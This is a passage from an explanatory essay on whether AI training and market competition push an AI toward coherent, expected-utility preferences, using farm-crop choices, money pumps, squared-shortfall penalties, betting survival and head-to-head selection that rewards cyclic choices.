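Training can change an AI's preferences even if the AI sees nothing wrong with them. If the farmer rewards average profit, training will favour choosing barley even when rice is available, and the AI will gradually stop responding to profits it might have missed.

This pressure would exist even if nobody tried a money pump. It penalises any choice with a lower average reward, whether or not the agent can be pumped, so it would also penalise an AI that maximised expected utility but bought insurance. If training works this way, it favours one particular utility function, in which value is proportional to the reward, and the coherence axioms play no part in explaining why.

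Training can penalise only choices that the AI actually faces. If the shed never contains rice during training, the AI plants barley whether or not it minds missed profits, and it gets the same reward either way. Rare choices cause a similar difficulty. An agent that pays 0.6 to swap A1 for A3 loses 0.6 on average, but the payoff from A3 varies widely. A trainer who saw only the results would need about 600 such choices before the loss was twice its standard error. If the choice came up once in a thousand rounds, that would take about 600,000 rounds.

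Traders might look for weaknesses that training missed, which is a serious risk for an AI that deals with people who know how it chooses. But critics of the coherence argument reply that an AI gains nothing from being immune to money pumps that no one attempts, and that swindlers have easier methods, such as lies and threats. Engineers might do better to teach the AI to recognise lies.

The critics also point out that competition hasn't eliminated majority voting on company boards, although such voting can produce cycles. If one of three directors ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

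Training can also create menu dependence if it rewards something other than the average payoff. Suppose the engineers penalise the AI on the farm by the square of its shortfall from the best available crop, so that large shortfalls count heavily. Barley has the lowest average penalty when only beans and barley are available, but beans have the lowest when rice is available too, as with the earlier acts that had the same payoffs. The better the training works, the more reliably the AI will switch from barley to beans when rice becomes available.

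Competition need not favour the highest average payoff either. In a 2026 online discussion of the independence axiom, one participant asked whether AIs that satisfy it would gradually gain more resources in a free market than AIs that don't. The answer depends partly on what it takes to survive in that market. Suppose that every year, each firm can bet any share of its money, with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. If firms always bet everything, their average wealth, counting those that go bankrupt, grows by a fifth each year, but only about six in a thousand survive for ten years. A firm that bets less has lower average wealth but a much better chance of surviving, and it can still be maximising expected utility.

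Head-to-head competition can reward cyclic choices. Suppose two copies of an AI each choose one act from the three-act cycle. They face the same draw, and the trainer keeps the copy that gets more. A2 beats A1 with probability 0.6. A3 beats A2 with probability 0.4, loses with probability 0.2, and otherwise ties. A1 beats A3 with probability 0.6. A copy that knows its rival's act should therefore choose A2 against A1, A3 against A2, and A1 against A3.

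This is the reverse of the regretful agent's cycle, because only winning matters, not the size of the lead. An AI trained this way could have a stable goal, winning, even though no single ranking of the three acts would fit its choices.
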